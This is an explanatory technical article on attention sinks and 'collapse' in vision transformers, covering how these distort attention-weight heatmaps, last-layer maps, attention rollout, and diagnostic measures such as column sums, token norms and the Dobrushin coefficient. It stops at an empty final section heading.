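# Attention collapse in vision transformers and its effect on attribution maps

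## Vision transformers, the class token and attribution maps

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector and classifies the image by exchanging information between these vectors through a mechanism called attention. An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each part of an image by its importance to a model's output. People often make attribution maps from a vision transformer's attention weights, because attention already produces a weight for every square and drawing those weights as a picture takes a few lines of code.

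A vision transformer can label a photograph of a bird correctly while the brightest spot in its heatmap is a patch of empty sky. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found such isolated peaks in three widely used families of models and none in a fourth. The peaks tend to sit in uniform background, on patches that look much like their neighbours. The sky is very unlikely to have determined the label. Such a peak can appear because the attention weight measures something other than importance, or because the vector at that position no longer describes the sky, and both occur in practice.

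### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, and most later models change it little. The model divides an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ non-overlapping patches of $P \times P$ pixels. With the common settings of 224 × 224 pixels and $P = 16$, that makes a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. A learned linear projection maps the pixels of each patch to a vector of $D$ numbers, and the model adds a learned vector, the position embedding, that marks the patch's place in the grid. The sum is a patch token.

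The model then adds one extra token, the class token, written [CLS], to the front of the sequence. Its starting value is learned during training and is the same for every image, so it initially holds no information about the particular image. After the last layer, a small classifier takes only the final state of the class token as input. Any image-specific information that reaches the classifier must therefore have moved from the patch tokens into the class token through the network's layers.

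The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the size called ViT-Base (where $D = 768$) and 24 in ViT-Large (where $D = 1024$). A name such as ViT-L/14 gives the size and the patch width. Each layer has two parts. Self-attention moves information between tokens, and nothing else in the network does. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network, then processes every token separately. If $z$ stands for all the tokens entering a layer, the layer computes

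$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')).$$

The "$z\,+$" at the start of each formula is the skip connection, which keeps a token's old content so that each part of the layer only adds to it. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales every token's vector to a standard spread before the next computation, so a vector a hundred times longer than its neighbours is not automatically a hundred times longer when it enters attention.

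### Queries, keys, values and the softmax

Attention starts from three learned projections of each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ sets how strongly $i$ reads from $j$, and the value is what $i$ receives when it does. In symbols, with $d$ the length of the query vector,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j .$$

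The fraction is the softmax function. Row $i$ of the matrix $A$ holds the weights that token $i$ assigns to all tokens, including itself, and column $j$ holds the weights that all tokens assign to token $j$. Every weight is positive and every row sums to one.

The attention weights in each row sum to one. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that a query that matches no key well must therefore still put its full unit of weight somewhere. A larger weight for one token also leaves less for the others in that row. With 196 patches and a class token, an even spread would give each token about half a percent.

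A layer runs this computation in several parallel heads, each with its own projections, then joins the results and projects them back to $D$ dimensions. ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. One image therefore yields 144 attention matrices, each of size 197 × 197, and making a single heatmap requires selecting among them or combining them.

### What the class token receives

For the class token (index $C$) in one head, the weighted sum splits into a part from the token itself and a part from the patches:

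$$o_C = A_{CC}\, v_C + \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} A_{Ci}\, v_i .$$

Liang, Ge and colleagues (2022) start from this sum in *Not All Patches are What You Need*. Since $A_{Ci}$ sets how much of patch $i$ flows into the class token, they call it natural to assume that the weight indicates the patch's importance. Most attention heatmaps rest on the same assumption, though it usually goes unstated. Their method speeds up a model by keeping the patches with high weights and fusing the rest. In a preliminary test, they deleted the least-attended tokens at three layers of DeiT-S, a small supervised model, without retraining it. Keeping 90% of tokens at each layer lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 79.7%, while keeping half lowered it to 73.8%. The small drop at 90% is only weak support for the assumption, since vision transformers tolerate the loss of many patches anyway.

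The sum also shows where the assumption can fail. The class token receives the product $A_{Ci} v_i$ from patch $i$, so a large weight contributes almost nothing when the value vector is close to zero. In the first layer, $v_i$ describes patch $i$, but *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that by the last layer each patch token has also absorbed information from many others. A weight on the token at the sky's position may therefore be a weight on information about the bird. $A$ also leaves out the contributions of the skip connections and MLPs, which are a large part of the network's computation.

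Patches read from the class token too. The output for patch $i$ is

$$o_i = A_{iC}\, v_C + \sum_{j \in \text{patches}} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The class-to-patch attention weights $A_{Ci}$, which lie in the class token's row of the attention matrix, are the usual source of heatmaps. The patch-to-class weights $A_{iC}$ lie in its column and can differ from them, because queries and keys come from different projections. In the last layer, patch-to-class attention has no effect on a classifier that uses only the class token, since no later layer can carry the patches' updates to that token. In earlier layers, it can change the patch representations and so what the class token later receives from them.

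### The models that recur

The original vision transformers learned from labelled images, and the best models used a private collection of about 300 million. DeiT is a series of supervised training recipes that get strong results from the public ImageNet collection, and DeiT-III is a later recipe in the series.

DINO learns without labels by self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output on other views of the same image. Its attention maps became well known for outlining objects, and DINO is the family in which Darcet and colleagues found no peaks. DINOv2 extends the method to larger models and a large curated set of images. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled it further to a model of 7 billion parameters, distilled smaller models from it, and added a training phase called Gram anchoring that keeps the patch features from degrading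 over a long run. DINOv3's input also includes register tokens, which are extra tokens with no image content. The masked autoencoder (MAE) learns without labels in a different way, by hiding most of an image's patches and training the network to reconstruct them.

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions by giving matching pairs similar vectors, and OpenCLIP is an open replication of it on public data. SigLIP replaces CLIP's loss with a separate yes-or-no decision for every pairing of an image with a text. It has no class token, and an attention-pooling head at the end combines the patch tokens into one vector. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps this design, so a 256×256-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives a sequence of exactly 256 tokens. These models have no class-to-patch attention, so a heatmap has to come from the pooling head or from another method.

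### What an attribution map claims

An attribution map is meant to show which image regions most affect the model's output. Its faithfulness is the degree to which changing the high-scoring regions changes the output more than changing others. An attention weight describes how one head in one layer routes information, but tests are needed to establish whether it also identifies the regions that affect the output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, call it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention scores. They also note that attention is the same whichever class is being explained, so a photograph of a cat and a dog yields one map, which cannot explain "cat" and "dog" separately.

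Chefer and colleagues observe that it's unclear whether a good map should cover the whole recognised object or only the few places that determined the label. The answer depends on the map's use, and they list debugging, checking that a model is fair and unbiased, and downstream tasks. Someone debugging a model wants to know whether it relied on the background, and if it did, a neat outline of the object is misleading. *Weakly supervised segmentation*, by contrast, needs the full outline because it uses heatmaps to find an object's pixels when the training data have only image-level labels, as in *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025). Object discovery methods such as LOST also find objects from a pretrained model's features and attention, without supervision. LOST worked well on DINO but disappointingly on DINOv2, which led Darcet and colleagues to look for the peaks.

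*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) distinguishes a map of the routes into the class token from the pixels behind the prediction, and tests how well the two match. The match matters in factory inspection because an inspector may reject a part based on a scratch that the map highlights.

### What "collapse" can mean

Collapse occurs when attention, or an attribution map, concentrates on a few tokens that carry little information about the image content behind the prediction. "Collapse onto the class token" is ambiguous because it can refer to three different things that happen in the attention matrix, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

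Attention collapse can mean that the patches attend heavily to the class token, so the entries $A_{iC}$ in its column are large. The class token is then an attention sink, a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many other tokens, whatever its function. A heatmap drawn from the class token's row does not show the attention it receives from the patches. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that the class token was a sink in the early layers of two sizes of DINOv2 and one of OpenCLIP, and that patch tokens became the main sinks in deeper layers.

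It can also mean that the class token attends to itself, so that $A_{CC}$ is large. *Beyond [cls]* (Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues, 2024) measured this share across several model families. It falls with depth in models that learn by matching different views of an image, such as DINO, but stays high in MAE. MAE's class token spreads its remaining attention almost evenly over the patches, with an entropy close to 5.27, the maximum for 196 patches. Fine-tuning MAE for classification makes the attention to patches much more selective but raises the self-attention further, so a large $A_{CC}$ does not prove that anything has gone wrong. It does make heatmaps hard to read, because the usual procedure, described for instance in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026), leaves out $A_{CC}$ and arranges the remaining weights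 on the patch grid. Once the plotting software has stretched the colours to full range, the map no longer shows whether the patches received 5% of the attention or 95%.

The remaining meaning concerns maps that combine layers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers, after adding a weighted skip connection to each, and uses the class token's row of the product as the map. The class token's own entry in that row sums over every path that begins and ends at the class token. If the skip connection gets half the weight and $A_{CC}$ is 0.8 in each of 12 layers, the single path that never leaves the class token accounts for $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, of the row's total. If $A_{CC}$ is 0.2, it accounts for 0.2%. In both cases, paths that go out to a patch and return through patch-to-class attention increase the entry further. Chefer and colleagues drop this entry before drawing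 a map, which makes the map clearer without changing the ranking of the patches.

A bright spot in the sky of an attribution map requires a further kind of collapse, in which attention concentrates on sink patches. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) traces how some of these form in CLIP ViT-L/14. In layers 9 and 10, a few patches attend strongly to the class token and to themselves, and in layers 11 to 13 they draw a large share of attention from all tokens. Multiplying attention matrices across layers makes the effect worse, since a sink patch keeps accumulating weight once it has emerged. *ASAP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this accumulation to locate the sink and then discards redundant background around it. The search skips the class token's column, so it can only return a patch.

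Model families differ in how severe these artifacts are. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) compares attention maps from public models and reports heavy artifacts in DeiT-III and CLIP, but only one stray patch in an otherwise meaningful map from DINOv2. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, measure the effect in DINOv2-L on 100 photographs with known object outlines. They call a background patch "rogue" if it receives more of the class token's final-layer attention than any object patch in the same image. At layer 15, midway through the network, rogue patches direct 0.40 of their attention to the class token. In the final block, the class token gives 0.286 of its attention to rogue patches, 0.221 to ordinary background and 0.415 to the objects. The objects get the largest share, but it is spread over many patches,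 so the brightest points on the heatmap are all background.

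## From attention weights to a heatmap

Most attention heatmaps of vision transformers come from one of two procedures. The simpler one plots the class token's attention in the last layer, and the other, attention rollout, combines attention from all the layers. Both need only one forward pass with the attention weights saved, but turning those weights into an image involves several small choices that matter more than they seem to.

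### The last-layer map

DINO's well-known attention maps were of this kind. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) drew a separate map for each attention head in a model with 8 × 8-pixel patches.

To get a single map, people usually average the heads. If $\bar A$ is the mean of the last layer's attention matrices over its heads, the score of patch $i$ is

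$$m_i = \frac{\bar A_{Ci}}{\sum_{j \in \text{patches}} \bar A_{Cj}} .$$

The numerator is the class-to-patch attention weight. The class token's entry $\bar A_{CC}$ is excluded, and the division turns the remaining weights into shares that add up to 100%. If the model has register tokens, their entries must also be excluded because they don't correspond to positions on the patch grid. The plotting code then arranges the scores on the grid, enlarges it to the size of the image and colours it.

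Averaging weights every head equally. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head attends and found large differences in the lower layers, where some heads cover much of the image and others only the nearest patches. *GMAR* (2025) argues that an equal average dilutes the useful heads with less relevant ones, and weights them by gradients instead. A simpler option is to show one head. *When Geometry Aligns* (2026), which studies geometric transformations of hidden states, shows Head 0 of a chosen block because its maps were compact and focused on foreground objects, with little attention on the background. This is reasonable for an illustration, but using the map for attribution would be circular, because a head picked for its tidy outline of the object can't then serve as evidence that the model used the object.

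The last layer's attention doesn't always make a good heatmap either. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) reports that DINO's final class-token maps often highlight the main objects but are noisy, so its method searches all the heads in the network. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared ViT-B/16 models with different training. In the supervised model and in CLIP, attention from the middle layers onwards formed sparse, repeating patterns with no apparent spatial meaning. These patterns recurred across heads and layers, so averaging heads would not remove them. They appeared in the patch tokens' rows as well as the class token's row.

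The next steps, enlargement and normalisation, are cosmetic. Nearest-neighbour enlargement, which *Prior Knowledge-Guided Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2022) uses, leaves visible squares. Bilinear enlargement is more common and turns a single bright patch into a smooth blob, which looks more precise than a 16-pixel grid can be. Min-max normalisation sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, so a nearly flat map, such as one with scores from 0.50% to 0.52%, looks as colourful as a sharply peaked one. A colour bar with the original percentages would prevent this confusion, but few published maps have one.

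Laying the colours over the image can mislead too. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports an example with gradient-based maps from a convolutional network. Overlaid on pictures of silicon wafers, the maps seemed to vary with the type of defect. Viewed without the wafers, they all had nearly the same red blob in the upper-left corner. Most of the apparent variation had come from the wafers showing through.

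### Attention rollout

In a 12-layer model, the last layer's weights refer to tokens that 11 earlier layers have already mixed. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, devised attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Their starting point is a simplified layer with nothing in it but attention and the skip connection. Such a layer turns the tokens $V$ into $V + AV = (I + A)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Dividing by two makes each row sum to one again, which gives

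$$\tilde A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(I + \bar A^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad R = \tilde A^{(L)}\,\tilde A^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde A^{(1)},$$

where $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ is the head-averaged attention matrix of layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of layers. In practice:

1. Save the attention matrices of every layer and average each layer's matrices over the heads.
2. Add the identity matrix to each average and divide by two.
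3. Multiply the results, with the last layer on the left.
4. Take the class token's row of the product, drop its own entry, rescale the rest and draw them as before.

Some versions omit the division by 2, as Chefer and colleagues do in their formula for the rollout baseline. With 12 layers, this multiplies every entry by 4,096, but the final rescaling removes that factor.

The entry $R_{ij}$ sums the weights of all paths by which information from input token $j$ could have reached token $i$. At each layer, a path either stays at the same token through the skip connection or follows an attention weight to any token, including the same one. A path's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Over 12 layers there are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ ways to choose which layers use attention. Only 12 of them use it exactly once, while about 85% use it between four and eight times. Most of the paths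 that rollout sums therefore pass through several attention matrices.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, separated these paths by their number of attention steps. In the language models they examined, the full rollout looked much the same for different texts, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens such as the marker that opens a text. The weight was least concentrated in one-step paths. The team also trained an image classifier on maps from some models to recognise which text a map came from, then tested it on maps from another model. On Qwen2-1.5B it identified the text from 27.9% of the rollout maps, 52.6% of the one-step maps and 76.5% of the three-step maps. These scores also depend on how alike the models are, so they don't measure only what rollout loses. The result may not hold for images, because vision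 transformers lack a restriction found in many language models, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this restriction biases rollout towards the start of the text.

Rollout usually outperforms the last-layer map in direct comparisons. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer text transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out the input words one at a time and recorded the change in the prediction. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the class token's final-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger pretrained model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, they compared both maps with input gradients instead, and the correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. For ViT-Base, Chefer and colleagues found that rollout maps overlapped better than last-layer maps with the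 outlines of labelled objects (a mean overlap score of 55.4% against 46.4%), and that accuracy fell faster when they erased the pixels rollout ranked highest. They also found that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens.

The text experiment also gives a reason to drop the class token. In the first layer, the correlation falls from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout. The two differ there only because rollout adds the identity matrix, which raises only the class token's own entry in that token's row. The fall must therefore come from ranking that inflated entry among the words.

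Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method, attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from a token back to each input. Its scores correlated somewhat better with input gradients, but its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. Researchers have used attention flow much less on images.

Rollout is still commonly used. *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026) follows the four steps above with 12 heads and a 14 × 14 grid, scales the result to between 0 and 1, enlarges it bilinearly and overlays it on the scan at 45% opacity. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses almost the same recipe and also trains through the rollout computation, using a loss that depends on the map. Its reason for using rollout is that last-layer maps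 reflect only one layer and may misrepresent the information accumulated in the class token.

### A four-token example

An invented model with four tokens shows what rollout does when there is a sink. The tokens are the class token, a sink patch S, an object patch O and a background patch B. In every layer, every token has the same attention weights, with 0.60 on the class token, 0.25 on S, 0.10 on O and 0.05 on B. This uniformity is an extreme version of what *Teaching Matters* reported in supervised models and CLIP, where class and patch tokens shared their attention patterns.

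Since all rows of $A$ are equal and sum to one, $A \cdot A = A$, and any path that uses attention at least once gives $A$ again. Only the path that stays on the skip connection throughout gives $I$. Hence

$$R = 2^{-L} I + \left(1 - 2^{-L}\right) A .$$

With 12 layers, $2^{-12}$ is about 0.0002, so $R$ is almost exactly $A$. About 60% of the weight in the class token's row is on the class token itself. If we drop that entry and rescale the rest, S gets 62.5%, O gets 25% and B gets 12.5%.

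The last-layer map has the same percentages. So does a rollout over one layer or three, because in the class token's row the identity matrix only adds to the entry that the procedure throws away. Depth changes the other rows. A map drawn from the row of patch B, again without the class token, looks like this:

| Layers in the rollout | Share of S | Share of O | Share of B itself |
|---|---|---|---|
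| 1 | 18% | 7% | 75% |
| 3 | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| 6 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| 12 | 62% | 25% | 13% |

After one layer, most of the weight in B's map is on B itself. After 12 layers, B's map is nearly the same as the class token's, and so are the maps for S and O. A reader could not tell from the finished heatmap whether it was computed for the class token, which the classifier uses, or for a patch of empty background.

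The colouring then makes O look less important than its 25% would suggest. Min-max normalisation puts S at 1, O at 0.25 and B at 0, so the object's colour is close to the background's. Chefer and colleagues cut heatmaps at their mean to get object outlines for scoring. Here the mean is 33.3%, so only S would be kept. The map still correctly ranks O above B, and if S were removed before normalisation, O would be the brightest patch.

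### How similar the rows become in real models

Real attention matrices differ from layer to layer and their rows are not identical, so the formula for $R$ above no longer holds. The tendency for the rows to grow alike can still be measured, with the Dobrushin coefficient, a quantity from the theory of Markov chains. For a matrix $P$ whose rows are non-negative and sum to one,

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j \left|P_{ij} - P_{kj}\right| .$$

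This is the distance between the two most different rows of the attention matrix. It is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, applied it to rollout. Let $d$ be the number of tokens and $v$ the average of the rows of $R$. Their theorem states that

$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j \left|R_{ij} - v_j\right| \;\le\; \frac{2(d-1)}{d}\,\kappa(R).$$

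If the coefficient is small, every row of the rollout is close to $v$. Since $v_j$ is the total of column $j$ divided by $d$, the class token's map then shows how much all the tokens together draw on each patch. A sink scores highest in such a map. In the four-token example, $\kappa(R)$ is $2^{-12}$, and the absolute differences between each row and $v$ sum to less than 0.0004.

The theorem doesn't imply that $v$ is concentrated. Biccari and colleagues point out that perfectly uniform attention also has a coefficient of 0, and it would give a flat map. Equal rows and a dominant sink are separate problems, and the example has both by design.

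How quickly the coefficient falls with depth depends on the attention matrices. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, and for a single rollout factor $\kappa(\tfrac12(I+A)) \le \tfrac12(1+\kappa(A))$. Together these give

$$\kappa(R) \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\kappa(\bar A^{(\ell)})\right).$$

If every layer of a 12-layer model had $\kappa(\bar A) = 0.5$, the bound would be 0.03 and the rows would have to be nearly equal. With 0.9 in every layer, the bound would be 0.54, and the rows could still be nearly equal, because the bound is only an upper limit on how much they differ.

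Each layer's effect is also limited, because half of every rollout factor is the identity matrix. Biccari and colleagues prove that $\kappa(\tfrac12(I+A))$ is at least $(d-2)/(2(d-1))$, which is 0.497 for $d = 197$ tokens. A single layer can therefore shrink the distance between rows by a factor of about two at most, whatever its attention weights.

The experiments used tabular data, with models predicting a person's age from 72 blood measurements and other clinical variables. Each variable had one token, and there was no class token. The coefficient of the rollout, averaged over the test set, fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0008 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while prediction accuracy hardly changed. Rankings of all 72 variables by rollout and by a gradient-based attribution method were almost uncorrelated, although on average the two methods agreed on at least half of the top six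 variables.

In *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, Rola (2026) took measurements on 512 photographs per model. Rola first worked out when the single-layer bound $\tfrac12(1+\kappa(A))$ is exact. Among the pairs of tokens with the most different rows, there must be one in which each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Otherwise, the bound can be far too high. For example, if two tokens attend only to each other, their rows don't overlap, so $\kappa(A) = 1$ and the bound is 1. But adding the identity and halving makes the two rows identical, so the true coefficient is 0.

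| Model | Bound exact, patches only | Bound exact, all tokens | Mean bound on the rollout | Coefficient of the averaged rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 100% | 91.2% | 0.44 | 0.093 |
| DINOv2-B | 99.9% | 83.8% | 0.36 | 0.075 |
| DINOv2-L | 99.98% | 81.9% | 0.065 | 0.0022 |
| DINOv2-B without registers | 99.95% | 97.4% | – | – |
| DeiT-B | 90.9% | 90.7% | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.4% | 64.1% | – | – |

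The percentages are shares of all image-layer pairs. Random matrices meet the condition only 24–30% of the time. In DeiT-B and ViT-B/16, the failures occur in the later layers, and most are small. Almost every factor in DINOv2 is exact, but the bound for the whole rollout is still five to thirty times too large. The excess comes from multiplying the layers' coefficients and from averaging over images.

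Averaging rollouts over images can only lower the coefficient, so a value of 0.0022 for the mean of 512 rollouts does not show that the rows are nearly equal in each photograph. This matters to anyone reading a single heatmap. The bound, however, holds for each image. For DINOv2-L, it shows that the coefficient of a single image's rollout averages at most 0.065, so the patches' rows are close to equal. For the two smaller models, the bounds of 0.44 and 0.36 are too weak to show whether the same is true.

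These rollout figures cover only attention among the patches, excluding the class token and registers. Including these special tokens makes the single-layer bound fail more often in DINOv2, especially in the versions with registers, but changes almost nothing in the two supervised models. A sink can cause such a failure because it may receive more attention from another token than it gives itself. Rola also looked for the token responsible for the largest row difference in each layer of DINOv2. In about half the layers, it was a register or the class token, and leaving it out lowered the coefficient of the image-averaged attention by up to 0.16. In the other layers, it was an ordinary patch, and leaving it out made almost no difference. The special tokens often attend differently from the patches, so the class token's rollout map in DINOv2-L may not match the patches' maps as closely as those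 maps match each other.

### What attention weights leave out

DINOv2-L's patch features are good enough for segmenting images and estimating depth, both of which need different information at different positions. If the model consisted only of attention and equal skip connections, its patch tokens would end up nearly interchangeable. Rola takes this mismatch as a warning about rollout rather than a defect in the model, because whatever keeps the tokens distinct must lie in the parts that rollout omits. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) likewise describes rollout as a simplified model that keeps only the attention and identity matrices.

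The most direct omission in both procedures is the value vectors. Both would give S in the four-token example 62.5% of the map even if its value vector were close to zero. Value weighting corrects for this by including the size of the value vectors. TokenRank still uses only the attention weights, scoring tokens by the long-run behaviour of a random walk on the attention matrix.

Each head's result then passes through its own slice of a learned output projection matrix before it is added to the token. That matrix can shrink one head's contribution or make two heads cancel, and a plain average over heads doesn't account for either effect. Attention weights are also never negative, so a patch that counts against the predicted class adds to the map just as a supporting patch does. Chefer and colleagues identify this as a fault of rollout, because contributions that should cancel can add up to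 a high score.

Between attention layers, the MLP can amplify or erase what a token has just received, and layer normalisation also changes its scale. Rollout only approximates the skip connection, giving it a weight of one half everywhere, whereas DINOv2 multiplies the output of each attention and MLP block by learned factors, one for each component of the token's vector. Last-layer maps avoid the assumption about skip connections but rely on the token at each position still representing the patch that started there.

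Both procedures give the same map for every class, because the classifier acts only after the last attention layer. For the photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" is identical to the map for "dog".

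## How to tell that a map has collapsed

A finished heatmap is weak evidence of a collapse, because colouring and enlarging the map can imitate or hide one. Better evidence comes from the raw attention matrices and the lengths of the token vectors, saved at every layer for a few hundred unrelated images, with the class token and any registers included. Each of the usual measures takes only a line or two of code, and they often disagree, so it is better to run several.

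### Attention received by each token

The attention that token $j$ receives in one head is the sum of its column in the attention matrix. With $n$ tokens in all, including the special ones,

$$c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{ij}, \qquad r = \frac{\max_j c_j}{\operatorname{median}_j c_j}.$$

Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the column sums, which measure how much attention each token receives, average 1. A token with a far larger sum is an attention sink. The ratio $r$ is the largest column sum divided by that of a typical token, so it is 1 when attention is uniform. It comes from *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, a blog post that compares several model families.

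The ratio $r$ doesn't show how many sinks there are. Suppose a model has 257 tokens, $r$ is 292 and all the tokens that aren't sinks receive equal attention. A single sink would then take 53% of all attention, while four equal sinks would together take 82%. Dividing $c_j$ by $n$ gives the average weight on token $j$, which Fesser and colleagues call sink strength. Adding up the sink strengths of the few largest columns gives their total share of attention.

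Thresholds from language models don't work for vision transformers. Su and colleagues describe a rule that labels a token a sink if its column sum exceeds a set multiple of the mean, for example 1,000. The mean is 1 and no column sum can exceed $n$, the number of tokens, so no token in a 257-token model could qualify. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a multiple of 10 for two diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

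Averaging the heads before computing $r$ can hide a sink. In DINOv2-L, Fesser and colleagues found that some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images while others never had one. If one head out of 16 puts 0.9 of its attention on one of 257 tokens and the others attend uniformly, $r$ is 2,304 in that head but only 16 in the average. Fesser and colleagues count sinks in each head separately, recording one when at least 90% of the tokens place at least half of their attention on the same token. By this strict rule, a ViT-Large that they trained had only 0.45 sinks per image across the 368 heads they examined.

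Column sums are also an indirect guide to the heatmap, because the class token supplies only one of the 257 rows. A token could receive most of the patches' attention but little from the class token. Attention weights alone also can't show whether a token carries enough information to justify the attention it receives. Su and colleagues count a heavily attended token as a sink only if it carries little information.

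### Concentration in the class token's row

A measure closer to the heatmap is the share of the class token's attention that goes to its top few patches. With $m_i$ the patch shares from the last-layer map, which add up to 100%,

$$T_k = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} m_i .$$

If attention is spread evenly over 196 patches, $T_5$ is 2.6%. The class token's own entry $A_{CC}$ should be reported next to $T_k$, since the patch shares exclude it.

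A map with a high $T_5$ may be correct. If a small bird fills five patches, a good map should concentrate on them. Where object outlines exist, one can tell whether a high $T_5$ indicates collapse by looking for background patches that outrank every object patch, as Ma and colleagues did. A low $T_5$ doesn't rule out a bad map, since MAE's nearly uniform maps score close to the lowest possible value.

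*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* describes a test that needs no outlines. It labels a patch $t$ a sink if the head-averaged weight $\bar A_{Ct}$ is at least as large as $\bar A_{CC}$, the weight that the class token gives itself. The test applies at a layer soon after the sinks form, typically layer 13 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and layer 20 in DINOv2-L, counting from 0. Because the threshold is $\bar A_{CC}$, the test could miss real sinks in a model whose class token attends mostly to itself.

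### Token norms

The norm $\lVert z_j \rVert$ is the length of a token's vector. A token counts as high-norm if its norm exceeds a cut-off, which is hard to choose. Darcet and colleagues plotted a histogram of output norms for DINOv2-g, the largest model in the family, and saw two separate humps, with most tokens below 100 and a small group far above. They set the cut-off by hand at 150, which 2.37% of the tokens exceeded.

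The cut-off of 150 does not suit other models. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) uses 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. In DeiT3-S, a small DeiT-III model, most ordinary tokens have norms between 200 and 900, so a cut-off of 150 would flag nearly all of them.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, instead used the 98th percentile of each model's norms as the cut-off. This adapts to the model's scale but flags 2% of tokens even in a model with no outliers. The shape of the norm histogram is more informative. In their comparison, OpenCLIP-B had two humps and conspicuous artifacts, DeiT3-S had one hump with a long tail and a noisy map, and DINOv2-B had a narrow, symmetric distribution and a clean map. A cut-off makes most sense when it falls in a gap in the histogram.

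The choice of layer matters as much as the cut-off. Ma and colleagues measured norms in DINOv2-L after the second-to-last block, where the average norm was 523 for rogue background patches, 57 for object patches and 54 for ordinary background. They chose that block because the last one reduces the norms sharply.

### When norm and attention come apart

Darcet and colleagues used "artifact" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. Baxevanakis and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing attention maps with maps of the output tokens' norms. The two kinds of map look almost the same in DINOv2-g, but in DINOv2-L a patch can dominate the attention map and still have an ordinary norm at the output.

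The drop in norms in the last block probably explains part of this mismatch. That block computes attention from its input tokens, where the norms of the rogue patches are still about nine times as large as those of the others, but they shrink by the output. Anyone comparing a map with norms should therefore measure the norms at the input of the layer whose attention the map shows.

A patch can also have a high norm but receive little attention. Ma and colleagues found that rogue patches in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 had an average norm of 109, compared with 25 for other patches, yet received less than 1% of the class token's attention in the final layer, while objects received 52%. A norm cut-off would flag these rogue patches even though they hardly affect the last-layer map. They may still matter in earlier layers or in tasks that use the patch features directly.

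Layer normalisation removes most differences in norm between tokens before attention computes its keys, which is one reason a token's norm can fail to reflect how much attention it receives. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tested norms as detectors of image sinks in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Hidden-state norms separated sinks from other tokens in models built on Qwen3 and in Pixtral, but not reliably in Gemma-4. Key norms worked only when low values were taken to indicate sinks, because sinks had unusually small keys, and they also failed on Gemma-4. The direction of a token's key was a better indicator than its norm.

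Norm and attention don't reveal a dormant sink, a patch that becomes a sink only after a stronger one is masked. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* found about two or three high-norm sink patches per image in CLIP ViT-L/14. Masking the strongest caused another patch's norm to grow and that patch to take over its role, and masking that one brought up the next. A map that looks clean after its brightest patches are deleted therefore needs to be checked again after rerunning the network from the layer of the deletion.

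### Whether the same positions light up

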